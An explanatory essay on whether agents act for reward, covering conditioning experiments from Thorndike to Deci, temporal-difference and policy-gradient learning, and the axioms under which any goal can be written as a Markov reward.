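# Reward, punishment and motivation: whether any agent acts without a reward signal

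## What is a reward signal, and what is claimed for it?

Reward and punishment are among the oldest explanations of why animals, people and machines act as they do. In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike timed cats as they escaped from puzzle boxes, which led him to the law of effect: actions with pleasant outcomes become more likely, and actions with unpleasant outcomes less likely. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how computer scientists later turned such rules into learning algorithms, and how neuroscientists then found brain activity that resembled the algorithms. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that grew out of this work, trains a program by sending it a number after it acts. That number is a reward signal, and so is any other physical quantity that reaches a learner after it acts and changes how it will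 act.

People now often say that every agent acts for reward. This can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs. The example of a single mouse is enough to distinguish these meanings.

In *Region-specific weighting of sensory intensity and reward prediction error by dopamine signals*, Bouchard, Boutin and colleagues (2026) trained thirsty mice, with their heads clamped still, to associate a tone with water. The tone sounded for a second and a half, and then a drop of water came out of a spout. At first the mice licked when the water arrived. After several sessions they started licking soon after the tone began, about as vigorously as when they drank. When the researchers left out the water on a trial, the mice licked much less during the tone on the next one. Psychologists call this procedure classical conditioning, because the mouse's behavior does not affect whether the water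 comes. In operant conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's action, as it did for Thorndike's cats.

### Four things called reward

The water is a reward in the everyday sense, an outcome that a thirsty animal will take. Something inside the mouse must also change when the water comes, or the mouse would respond to the next tone just as it did before. Whatever causes that change is the teaching signal, technically called the "reward signal". In mammals the leading candidate is a burst of dopamine, a chemical messenger, which many neuroscientists interpret as a biological prediction error. The water may also feel good. Pleasure is a third sense of reward, and experimenters can only infer it in a mouse. Finally, an observer can write down a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, such as 1 for a drop of water and 0 for everything else.

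These can occur separately. Bouchard and colleagues cite experiments in which artificially activating dopamine release strengthened an action much as a real reward would, so the teaching signal occurred without the outcome. A mouse that has drunk its fill can receive the same outcome as before, the usual drop, and ignore it. A chess program receives a teaching signal after every game, and we can explain why its play improves without supposing that it enjoys winning.

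Unlike the others, a reward function need not exist inside the agent. For a machine, it usually exists in code. *Reinforcement Learning*, a long survey of the field (Murphy, 2025), describes it as something the user defines to encourage a desired behaviour. For an animal, observers have to guess the function, and their guesses differ. The obvious guess for the mouse is one point per drop. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023), which used a very similar task, describes the mouse as reducing the time it takes to collect each drop. Both functions fit an animal that licks when it hears a tone.

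Reinforcement learning divides the world into an agent and its environment. Lecture slides based on the standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, place the computation of reward in the environment because the agent cannot change it arbitrarily, and they warn that an agent in this technical sense is not like a whole animal. On that reading, the parts of the mouse's brain that register thirst and water belong to the environment of the part that learns, so the reward signal comes from inside the mouse's head even though the water comes from the spout.

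### Agents, motivation and the meaning of "negative"

An agent is a system that selects actions in response to what it observes, and so affects what happens next. The mouse is an agent because it collects the drop sooner if it is already licking when the drop arrives, even though licking cannot make the spout deliver. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The mouse's policy might be to lick whenever the tone sounds, or to lick with an 80% chance at each tone.

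Motivation is whatever starts, directs and sustains an agent's actions. Thirst is a large part of the mouse's motivation, which is why the experimenters restrict its water. A mouse with free access to water could remember everything it had learned about the tone and still sit idle, so a theory of learning alone doesn't explain why the mouse moves.

Psychologists call a consequence of an action reinforcement if it makes the action more likely to recur, and punishment if it makes the action less likely to recur. Behaviourists, who set out to explain behaviour without appeal to inner states, divided each type according to whether the action adds something or takes something away. Toomey (1999), in *Positive & Negative Reinforcement & Punishment in Operant Conditioning*, presents the scheme as a two-by-two chart. Applying the chart to the mouse requires changing the experiment to an operant one,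 in which a lick during the tone determines what happens next.

| | The mouse licks more in future | The mouse licks less in future |
|---|---|---|
| **The lick adds something** | Positive reinforcement: a lick brings water | Positive punishment: a lick brings a puff of air in the face |
| **The lick removes something** | Negative reinforcement: a lick stops an unpleasant noise | Negative punishment: a lick makes the water spout retract |

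In negative reinforcement, "negative" means that something unpleasant is taken away, and the relief strengthens the behaviour. Negative reinforcement is therefore not a kind of punishment, although *Positive and negative reinforcement*, a Wichita State University guide for instructors, singles it out as the term that students confuse with punishment. Toomey classes escape and avoidance learning as negative reinforcement.

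Misreading such a situation can cause practical problems. In *Rethinking Negative Reinforcement in Zoo Animal Welfare*, Heidenreich and Pedersen (2026) describe a tiger at Copenhagen Zoo that behaved aggressively towards a caregiver. They argue that distance from people maintained the aggression, because an animal is more likely to repeat aggression that drives a person back. Staff had tried to win the tiger over with food, and it ate while keeping its eyes fixed on the person. Each time it settled, the person moved closer, so in the table's terms the staff were punishing calm. Heidenreich and Pedersen recommend using distance as the reinforcer, so that the person withdraws when the animal behaves as the keepers want.

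The table's positive and negative categories can overlap. Turning on a heater, for example, both adds warmth and removes cold. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* notes a continuing debate over whether trainers should abandon the distinction altogether. *Medial prefrontal cortex suppresses reward-seeking behavior with risk of punishment* (2024) compares animals that risked an air puff with animals that risked losing a reward. The puff worked as a punisher for acting, but a reinforcement learning model explained the missing reward better as positive reinforcement for doing nothing than as negative punishment.

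### Value, delay and the prediction error

The trained mouse responds to the tone almost as it responds to water, even though the tone does not relieve its thirst. Reinforcement learning describes this by distinguishing the reward an agent receives now from value, which is the total future reward, usually discounted for delay, that the agent can expect from a situation or an action.

Discounting works by multiplication. A number γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of waiting, so that the total counted from the present is

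r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward on this step, r₂ the reward on the next, and so on. This total is the return, and value is the expected return. Murphy gives the example of a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and at 17 steps it is worth 0.84, so faster routes score slightly higher. If one step lasts a tenth of a second, 15 steps happen to be the length of the mouse's tone, and 0.86 is then the value of the moment the tone begins. With γ = 0.95 it would be only 0.46, and with γ = 0 the future would count for nothing. Discounting also keeps the total finite when there is no last step. Murphy offers a further reading, on which 1 − γ is the probability that everything ends at the next step.

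No one gives the mouse these values, so it has to estimate them. Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton and Barto introduced in the 1980s, does this by correcting each estimate with the reward prediction error at the next step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) := V(s) + αδ

Here s is the present situation, s′ is the next one, and r is the reward received between them. V(s) is the current estimate of the value of s. The prediction error δ (delta) is the difference between the reward received or newly foreseen and the reward expected. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how much of that error is added to the estimate.

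Suppose the tone counts as one situation, the water is worth 1, and the trial then ends, so V(s′) is 0 and γ drops out of the sum. Let α be 0.1. The mouse starts out expecting nothing. It gets water on three trials, and then the experimenter withholds it.

| Trial | Reward r | V(tone) before | Prediction error δ | V(tone) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
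| 3 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.271 | −0.271 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.244 | −0.244 | 0.220 |

If the water had kept coming, the estimate after n trials would have been 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.65 after ten trials and just over 0.9 after twenty-two. The error shrinks as the estimate grows, until fully expected water produces no further learning. If the experimenter then turns off the water, the first error is close to −1 and the estimate falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.729. Psychologists call the corresponding fading of the animal's response extinction. It can happen without anything unpleasant touching the mouse, because the absence of water that the mouse expected is enough.

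The choice of α matters a good deal. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx works through a similar case with a mouse, a sound and a piece of cheese. He leaves α out for simplicity, which amounts to setting it to 1. Such a mouse would be certain of cheese after one pairing and would stop expecting it after hearing the sound once without cheese.

The rule also roughly accounts for what Bouchard and colleagues saw. In their trained mice, one more cued drop slightly increased licking on the next trial, while one omission sharply reduced it. From a model of their recordings, they estimated the strength of the link between tone and water at 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Using that estimate as V(tone) gives an error of +0.18 for an extra drop and −0.82 for an omission. The larger error for an omission matches the larger change in licking, but this is weak support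 for the rule, since a limit on how fast a mouse can lick would produce some of the same pattern.

The term γV(s′) had no effect in this example, but it matters if a light comes on before the tone. Let γ be 0.9. On the first trial the tone has no value yet, so the light's value doesn't change. By the second trial the tone has a value of 0.1, so the step from light to tone gives an error of 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.09, and the light gains a value of 0.009. The light's value is about 0.025 after the third trial and eventually settles at 0.9. No water arrives when the light gives way to the tone, so the light gains value only because the tone has gained value. This is how credit travels backwards from an outcome to its early signs. It also lets the rule account for second-order conditioning, in which an animal comes to respond to a cue that has only ever preceded another cue. Dudhabhate and Costa count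 this among the rule's advantages over earlier models of conditioning.

### From learning to licking

A value for the tone does not by itself determine whether the mouse licks. The mouse could learn a separate value for each action in each situation, such as licking or waiting during the tone, and choose the action with the higher value. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy itself.

The simplest of them is an algorithm called REINFORCE. In the operant version of the experiment, where water comes only if the mouse licks during the tone, a single adjustable number θ (theta) could set the probability of a lick. The learner tries an action and adds up the discounted reward that follows. It then works out which small change in θ would have made that action more probable, and moves θ in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward. If the probability of licking starts at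 0.5, one rewarded lick might raise it to 0.51. A trial on which the mouse waits and gets nothing leaves θ unchanged. Over hundreds of trials, rewarded licks make licking more likely, although the learner never estimates the tone's value. In practice, engineers usually subtract a baseline, often an estimate of value, from the reward. Outcomes better than expected then raise an action's probability and worse ones lower it, so the learner is again using something like the prediction error.

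This method runs into trouble in the original experiment, where the water comes regardless. Licking and waiting both earn 1, so the pushes towards each cancel on average. A policy-gradient learner that counted drops would not learn to lick early, but mice do. Coddington and colleagues dealt with this by scoring speed. Their untrained mice heard a half-second tone and received sweetened water a second after it ended, whatever they did, and over some 800 trials they became steadily quicker to collect it. The researchers fitted a value-learning model and a REINFORCE-type policy model to this behaviour, with equal numbers of free parameters. The policy model fitted better across the nine mice. The sample is small and the comparison covers only two particular models, but it is enough to show that learning from reward need not involve learning to predict it.

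### Acting with the reward switched off

In both methods, r appears only in the step that changes the learner. The temporal-difference rule uses it to correct a value, and REINFORCE uses it to adjust θ. To choose an action, the agent only observes its situation and applies the policy or stored values that training produced. An engineer can therefore freeze a trained program and delete the code that computes its reward without changing how it behaves.

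This is different from leaving the learning on and setting the reward to zero. The program then registers every outcome as worse than predicted, and its behaviour fades, as in the lower rows of the table of trials. Agents that choose by imagining possible futures and scoring them, which Murphy treats under model-based reinforcement learning, are a partial exception to the general point. They use a reward function as they act, but it is stored or learned, so no signal has to arrive from outside.

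For the length of one trial, a trained mouse behaves much like the frozen program. *An auditory cortical-striatal circuit supports sound-triggered timing to predict future events* (2025) describes mice that learned to expect water a second and a half after a sound. After the mice had trained for 7 to 10 days, the experimenters withheld the water on 10 to 20 per cent of trials. The mice still licked before and during the moment when the water was due, so past water was enough to produce the licking on those trials.

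The comparison has limits, because nobody can freeze a mouse's learning and because the brain's reward system may also affect behaviour at the moment of action. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) compares trials on which the same odour predicted the same reward. Mice licked more in anticipation when the dopamine response to the odour was largest than when it was smallest. This is a correlation, and a common cause such as alertness could explain it. But it raises the possibility that the signal that taught the mouse to lick also helps trigger the licking, which has no counterpart in the frozen program.

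### The four claims

When people say that agents act because of reward, they may be making any of four claims. The *learning claim* is that reward shaped the behaviour. The *activation claim* is that the agent needs a working reward system to act now. The *pursuit claim* is that the agent acts to get reward. The *description claim* is only that someone can write the agent's goal as a reward function.

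The learning claim can hold where the activation claim fails. If a drug silences the mouse's reward system after training and the tone still sets it licking, then the mouse learned to lick through reward but can now do so without its reward system. The reverse is also possible. An untrained mouse will lick at water that touches its mouth, although it did not learn to do so from any reward in the experiment. If the drug stopped this licking, the activation claim would be true of it and the learning claim false.

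Learning from reward is easy to mistake for pursuing it, because a mouse that licks because of past water looks just like a mouse that licks to get more. Training might have only connected the tone to licking, without creating any expectation of water. Alex Turner makes this point about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target*. Turner argues that rewarding a program for picking up trash strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise trash and put it away. The resulting system deals with trash but need not seek the reward. This argument, which rests on how the update works, shows that learning from reward does not imply pursuing it. It cannot show that pursuit never develops, since reward could also strengthen a policy that represents and seeks reward.

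Pursuit can also occur without the corresponding training. A person in the mouse's place who had been told that water follows the tone would lean towards the spout at the first tone.

In the pursuit claim, "reward" could mean the water, the teaching signal or the pleasure. Suppose a lever set off the signal but left the mouse thirsty. The mouse would press the lever and ignore the spout if it was after the signal, but not if it was after water. Standard reinforcement learning hides this difference by using one number both to update the learner and to define what it should maximise. It is difficult to find anything in people that does both, which De Font-Reaulx calls the puzzle of reward. He answers it by separating the two roles. On his account, the signal is evidence about what is worth having rather than the thing worth having, much as the image on the retina is evidence about how far away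 something is.

The description claim requires the least of the agent. A clockwork mouse could be built to put out its tongue whenever a microphone inside it picks up the tone. It would perfectly maximise a reward function that gives 1 for a tongue out during the tone and 0 for anything else, yet it would not have learned from reward, would have no reward system to silence, and would not want anything. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising a running total of reward, belongs with this claim. Even if the hypothesis is correct, it does not settle whether a given mouse learned by reward, needs reward to move, or wants reward.

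## Which experiments supported the reward account of behaviour, and which contradicted it?

Thorndike's experiments with cats gave the first systematic evidence for the reward account. A cat could open the door of its puzzle box by moving a latch, but at first it managed this only after a struggle. Dallas Baptist University's *Thorndike's Puzzle Box* describes how, on later trials, the cat gave up the actions that had failed and got out sooner. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) treated an animal as a "bundle of original and acquired connections between situation and response", and the law of effect was his rule for how those connections change. Appalachian State University's *Thorndike's Law of Effect* reproduces the part of the law which says that the greater the satisfaction or discomfort that accompanies or closely follows a response, the more the response's connection with the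 situation changes.

This strict form of the learning claim rules out the pursuit of reward. The psychologist Eliot Hearst explains that, in Thorndike's view, the animal does not learn to expect anything. Instead, satisfaction establishes a link between the box and the movement, so the next time the cat is in the box, it more or less feels like making that movement.

### Skinner's lever and Hull's drives

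B. F. Skinner kept the idea that consequences shape behaviour but left satisfaction out of his account. He defined a reinforcer only by its effect on behaviour, regardless of whether the animal enjoyed or needed it. In his first experiment, according to the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2016), a food-deprived rat uncovered a tray to reach small pieces of food, and each movement of the cover pushed a recording pen up one unit. The slope of the line showed how fast the rat was eating, and it flattened as the meal went on. Later rats pressed a lever for pellets. Skinner called such behaviour operant because it operates on the animal's surroundings.

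Clark Hull, a psychologist at Yale, proposed that food pellets reinforce behaviour through drive reduction. He argued in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949) that a stimulus gains power to evoke a response when the two occur together and the bodily signals of a need, such as hunger, then diminish. A neutral event that regularly accompanies this relief, such as the click of a food dispenser, also becomes a reinforcer. Hull called this secondary reinforcement.

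Hull also proposed an equation for how habits turn into action:

E = D × V × K × J × H

E is the strength of the tendency to respond, D is drive, V is the intensity of the cue, and K is the size of the incentive. J shrinks the longer the reward is delayed, much as the powers of γ do in modern reinforcement learning. H is the strength of the habit, which grows with the number of reinforcements N as 1 − 10⁻ᵃᴺ, where a is a constant. Because E is the product of the other terms, an animal with no drive should do nothing it has learned to do. Hull put the peak of hunger drive at about 59 hours without food, and calculated that after about 100 hours a starving animal would be too weak to respond.

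### Is the law of effect circular?

If a reinforcer is whatever strengthens behaviour, then "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" looks true by definition. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, raised this objection to Thorndike, who had defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to keep. Postman argued that experimenters could usually find out what satisfies an animal only by running the learning experiment, so they could not then cite the satisfaction as the cause of the learning.

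In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, Meehl (1950) replied with a thought experiment. A Martian who has never wanted anything watches a rat in a T-shaped maze, and after some trials the rat nearly always turns right. Turning right takes the rat towards a green wall, twists its body, puts it in a box made of knotted wood, and brings it closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus. It also leads to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these one at a time and discovers that only the seeds matter. The Martian then gives seeds only when a rat pulls a chain, presses a lever or rolls a marble, and hungry rats learn those responses too.

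The second step removes the circularity, since the seeds could have worked in the maze and failed at the lever. Under Meehl's Weak Law of Effect, anything that reinforces one learnable response will reinforce the others. His Strong Law is the further claim that no response is ever learned without such a reinforcer. Both laws could be false, but the evidence for the weak one was good. Psychologists in Meehl's day used food to train almost any behaviour they liked, and if the training failed, they did not suspect that the food was the cause.

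The word "learnable" still lets an experimenter explain away any failure by saying that the animal cannot learn that response, so Meehl required separate proof that it can. He allowed for exceptions, such as a very hungry cat that has to carry fresh liver across a room and leave it in a box to get its food. In 1961 the animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland described an actual exception, a raccoon that had learned to put a coin in a container for food. Given two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together instead of letting go. The raccoon could make the response and the food was a proven reinforcer, so the Weak Law has limits that depend on the species. It is still a useful rule, and because it can have exceptions, it is more than a definition.

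### Tolman and Honzik's maze

Experimental evidence had challenged the Strong Law before Meehl named it. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a difficult maze, one trial a day for 17 days, and counted wrong turns. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never did, and the third found it only from day 11 onwards.

Ormrod (2007), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, explains that if learning requires reinforcement, the always-fed rats should have improved and the never-fed rats should have continued to perform poorly. The switched group should have performed poorly until day 11, then improved gradually, as the always-fed group had from day 1.

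The always-fed rats made steadily fewer errors. The never-fed rats also improved, but only slightly, according to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The experimenters treated the switched group exactly like the never-fed group until the end of the day 11 run, when they gave it food for the first time, so day 12 was the first run the food could affect. On day 12 the switched rats' errors fell sharply, and Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that they performed as well as the always-fed rats. Ormrod adds that they later outperformed them.

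After a single meal, they therefore did as well as rats that had eaten in the maze eleven times. If food gradually strengthens correct turns, as in the earlier example of a mouse with a learning rate of 0.1, one meal should have taken the rats only a tenth of the way. Tolman concluded that they had been learning the maze for ten days without showing it, which he called latent learning. In his view, reward mainly affects performance, meaning whether an animal uses what it knows. Similarly, a commuter may learn where a pharmacy is by walking past it for years, but go in only on the day they have a headache.

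Tolman also thought that animals act on expectations, and another experiment from the period supports this view better than it supports Thorndike's law. Ormrod describes how Elliott trained some rats to run a maze for bran mash, which they liked, and others for sunflower seeds, which they liked less. On the tenth day the bran-mash rats got sunflower seeds instead, and they slowed down until they were slower than the rats that had received seeds throughout. Both groups were by then getting the same reward, and the slower group had earlier received the better one. The difference makes sense if the rats ran partly because of what they expected to find.

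### Were the unfed rats really unrewarded?

Behaviourists replied to Tolman and Honzik that food is not the only reinforcer in a maze, because a rat that reaches the end also gets out. *Tell me why*, a review of episodic memory, attributes the slight improvement of the never-fed rats to the small reward of leaving the maze.

By Meehl's standard, that reply needs independent evidence that leaving the maze is reinforcing. Taniuchi, Ohgi and Nishikawa provide some in *Returning to home cage serves as an effective reward for maze learning*. They gave one group of hungry rats food at the end of a maze, let a second group walk straight back to their home cage, and lifted a third group out by hand. The rats that walked home learned about as well as the fed ones. Those lifted out did significantly worse than both, possibly because they disliked the handling. An earlier paper, *'Return to Home Cage'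 as a Reward for Maze Learning* (2006), reports a similar result in mice, which needed about as many trials to learn when the reward was a familiar cage as when it was food pellets. If Tolman and Honzik lifted their rats out, as experimenters commonly did, the unfed rats had a reinforcer, but probably a weak one.

A weak reinforcer could be enough. In Hull's 1949 equation the habit H depends on how many reinforcements there have been, while their size enters separately through K. Suppose that leaving the maze gives a K of 0.2 and food a K of 0.9, that a is 0.1, and that D, V and J are all 1. (These numbers are only illustrative, and Hull defined K by the weight of food, so a value for leaving the maze has to be guessed.)

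| Run | Earlier reinforcements N | Habit H | Incentive K | Tendency E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-fed rats, day 2 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| Always-fed rats, day 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Switched rats, day 11 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Switched rats, day 12 | 11 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.83 |

The switched rats rise from 0.18 to 0.83 overnight, exactly matching the always-fed group. The never-fed rats rise slowly and level off near 0.2. So a theory in which all learning requires reinforcement can reproduce the main result, although it does not explain why the switched rats then overtook the others.

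This defence means accepting Tolman's distinction between what the rat has learned (H) and what makes the rat show it (K). The maze study therefore refutes the simple view that an animal's behaviour directly measures how much reward has taught it, but it does not refute the Strong Law. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the persistent claim that these experiments prove reinforcement unnecessary. He also rejected the claim that Skinner thought all learning required reinforcement.

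What rats do before food arrives affects the results. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (2026) describes work in which Karn and Munn compared rats that had only got used to confinement with rats that had explored the maze. For one exploring group, each trial ended when the rat reached the empty spot where food would later appear, so a behaviourist could still argue that release from the maze rewarded that route. A better test would take rats out at random places, so that no particular route led to release. Latent learning has also appeared in mazes with one-way doors, so it doesn't depend on rats being able to retrace their steps.

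Tolman also proposed that rats learn a map. He and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered 18 other alleys. More rats chose an alley that pointed roughly at the food than any other. This result is less well supported than latent learning. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a 2026 meta-analysis, finds that it replicates poorly and that there is little evidence that rats take shortcuts. In the original training, the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so the rats may have headed for the lamp. Latent learning does not require a map, because a rat could learn the order of the turns without learning the overall layout.

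### Harlow's monkeys

Drive reduction holds that reinforcement is the easing of a need. Unlike the other versions of the reward account, it therefore predicts that an animal with no unmet need will neither learn nor work.

In *Learning Motivated by a Manipulation Drive* (1950), Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer tested whether monkeys would learn without an external reward. They gave four rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of latches, including a hook and a hasp, and reassembled it over twelve days whenever the monkeys took it apart. Four other monkeys had the same puzzle with the latches already undone. Opening the puzzle gave the monkeys neither food nor access to anything else. The first four still learned to open it efficiently, and in later tests they did far better than the others. Adding food to the puzzle afterwards tended to disrupt the monkeys' performance.

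Hull's followers could attribute the monkeys' latch-opening to secondary reinforcement, since laboratory monkeys have often found food by handling things. But a secondary reinforcer should lose its effect when food never follows, and these monkeys got better at opening latches over twelve days with no food reward. Harlow and his colleagues concluded that there is a drive to manipulate objects, as basic as hunger. This explanation is again circular if the only evidence for the drive is that monkeys manipulate things.

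The solution is again to test the reward on a different task. In 1953 Robert Butler, who worked in Harlow's laboratory, put monkeys in a closed box with two doors of different colours. Pushing the correct door gave a short view of the room outside, and the monkeys learned which colour to push. A view can therefore teach a discrimination, just as food can, and it passes Meehl's test without relieving any known bodily need. Similarly, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed in 1950 that saccharin reinforces hungry rats although it does not nourish them. Hull could partly account for this result, because he defined reinforcement as a reduction in the signals of a need, which a sweet taste might weaken temporarily. Nobody has identified a comparable signal for wanting to open a latch.

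Drive reduction is therefore wrong as a general theory of reward, though it describes some of what food does for a hungry animal. The law of effect still holds if its reinforcers include things to look at, puzzles and probably novelty. Later researchers extended this list to machines by computing rewards for curiosity. As the list grows, the law's content depends more on testing whether each new reinforcer also works on a second task.

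### Paying people for what they enjoy

The disruption that food caused in Harlow's monkeys went largely unexplored for twenty years. Then the psychologist Edward Deci asked what payment does to people who already like a task. In *Effects of Externally Mediated Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (1971), he had 24 students solve puzzles with plastic blocks over three sessions. In the second session, half earned a dollar for each solution. Deci left the room for eight minutes in every session, and the students could continue with the puzzles or read magazines. The paid students spent more of that time on the puzzles while they were being paid. In the third session, without payment, they spent about 50 seconds less on the puzzles than in the first, while the unpaid students spent about 28 seconds more. With so few people, the difference did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance.

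Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett got a clearer result in 1973 with 51 preschool children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the pens were out again during free play. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of that time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised.

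By the 1990s there were enough such experiments to combine, and two groups of researchers combined them and disagreed. Both reported the effect size d, the difference between rewarded and unrewarded groups in standard deviations, with a negative number meaning that the rewarded people later did less. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) pooled 96 studies and concluded that reward overall does not harm intrinsic motivation. Their d for time freely spent on the task was −0.04, although for tangible rewards such as money and prizes it was about −0.2. Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) pooled 128 studies and got −0.24 for all rewards and −0.34 for tangible ones. Their more detailed results were these:

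| Type of reward | Effect on later free-choice work (d) | Effect on reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| For taking part | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| For finishing the task | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| For doing well | −0.28 | No reliable effect |
| Praise | +0.33 | +0.31 |

Much of the disagreement came from which results each side averaged together. Deci's group objected that Cameron and Pierce had combined interesting tasks with dull ones, where people had no interest to lose. They also objected that Cameron and Pierce had averaged praise with prizes, so the benefits of one cancelled the harm of the other. Cameron and Pierce, with Katherine Banko, replied in 2001 with an analysis of 145 studies, and in its subtitle they called pervasive harm a myth. This time they separated dull tasks from interesting ones, and they conceded that rewards reduce later work on interesting tasks when the rewards are tangible,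 promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people do. They found no harm, and sometimes a benefit, from rewards tied to a standard of performance, but the two sides never settled that point.

The papers' results are more alike than their titles suggest. Promising people a prize for merely doing something enjoyable tends to reduce how much they do it afterwards, by perhaps a third of a standard deviation, while praise tends to increase it. The effects on reported interest are weaker, which is a reason to be cautious about the usual interpretation that payment destroys enjoyment. People may stop working on a puzzle because the job seems finished, even though they still like puzzles.

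The law of effect correctly predicts that Deci's students would do more while they were paid, but it also predicts that their effort would gradually return to its starting level once the money stopped. Instead, it fell below that level. Elliott's rats also fell below their controls when the bran mash ran out, which a behaviourist can cite as a similar result. But the children who got a surprise certificate lost a reward too, and they kept drawing. They differed from the promised group in what they had been told before they started drawing, and a law about the consequences of past actions does not account for that difference.

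## Can every goal be written as a reward to be maximised?

The children who drew less after receiving a promised certificate are awkward for the law of effect, but not for the description claim. An observer could still write a reward function for such a child, with points for the pleasure of drawing, points for a certificate and a deduction for feeling rewarded for play. If such a function fits everything anyone does, the description claim is true but may tell us very little. If some goals can't be written this way, the claim is false as it stands.

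Sutton's reward hypothesis is that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising expected total reward over time. (The later proposal that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence is a separate claim.) Testing the hypothesis requires a definition of a goal that doesn't mention reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling, Martin and colleagues treat a goal as a preference ordering over possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then work out exactly which orderings a reward function can reproduce.

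### The five axioms

An ordering must satisfy five axioms. The first four come from the theory of rational choice that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. In the table, they apply to the preferences of the owner of a self-driving taxi.

| Axiom | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Completeness** | For any two outcomes, the owner prefers one or is indifferent | The owner can rank a fast trip that drains the battery against a slow one that saves it |
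| **Transitivity** | Preferences do not go round in circles | An owner who prefers the motorway to the ring road, and the ring road to the city centre, prefers the motorway to the city centre |
| **Independence** | Mixing the same third outcome into both options does not change the preference | An owner who prefers the motorway to the ring road also prefers "heads motorway, tails stay parked" to "heads ring road, tails stay parked" |
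| **Continuity** | If one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good as it | Some small chance of a crash makes a punctual trip exactly as good as a safe but late one |

If the owner's preferences satisfy these four conditions, each whole history can be given a number, called its utility, such that the owner always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The reward for each step could then be the amount by which it raises the utility of the day so far. But that amount may depend on everything that has happened since the morning, while reinforcement learning normally uses a reward that depends only on the latest step, which researchers call a Markov reward.

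The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, closes this gap. It requires that when the same step comes before two possible evenings, the difference in their worth shrinks by a factor γ that depends only on that step. Suppose evening A is worth 10, evening B is worth 4, and the step is a stop to recharge, with a reward of 2 and a γ of 0.5. Recharging and then A is worth 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 7, and recharging and then B is worth 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4, so the difference shrinks from 6 to 3.

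Preferences don't come with numerical values, so Bowling and colleagues state the axiom as indifference between two gambles. In this example, one gamble gives a two-thirds chance of recharging and then A, and a one-third chance of B alone. The other swaps A and B, and both gambles are worth 6.

Their theorem works in both directions. A preference ordering satisfies all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward r and a discount γ such that

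u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

where u is utility, t is the first step and h is the rest of the history. The hypothesis is therefore true of the goals that satisfy the axioms and false of the others, so the question is whether goals have to satisfy them.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments that people's choices often violate the first four axioms. Bowling and colleagues reply that the axioms apply to a goal, not to the behaviour of someone pursuing it, and that a person can pursue a consistent goal badly. This is a fair answer to experiments on human error, but it doesn't address goals that still violate an axiom after careful thought.

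### Goals that break the axioms

Some options may have no common measure, which would violate completeness. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) gives the examples of happiness versus justice and a walk on the beach versus breakfast. Being unable to compare two things differs from being indifferent between them. Someone torn between careers in law and music will usually still be torn if the law firm adds £100 to the salary, whereas someone indifferent would now choose law.

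Adding detail to the agent's description of its situation, called enlarging the state, does not help here, because the person does not lack information. Two reward signals, one for each value, can represent the gap if one career ranks above another only when it does at least as well on both. But then there is no single total to maximise, and the person has to choose in some other way.

Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, extend this argument to evolution. Grass and grasshoppers survive in different ways, and no common scale ranks one above the other. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution maximises a single reward, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a grasshopper's own goals can be written as a single reward, since a grasshopper never has to compare its way of surviving with that of grass.

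Absolute prohibitions violate continuity. Suppose the taxi's owner will not accept any increase in crash risk, however small, for punctuality. A single reward has to give a crash some finite penalty. If the penalty is 1,000 and punctuality is worth 1, the taxi will accept any extra risk below one in a thousand to be on time. Raising the penalty to a million lowers that threshold but doesn't remove it, and neither does enlarging the state.

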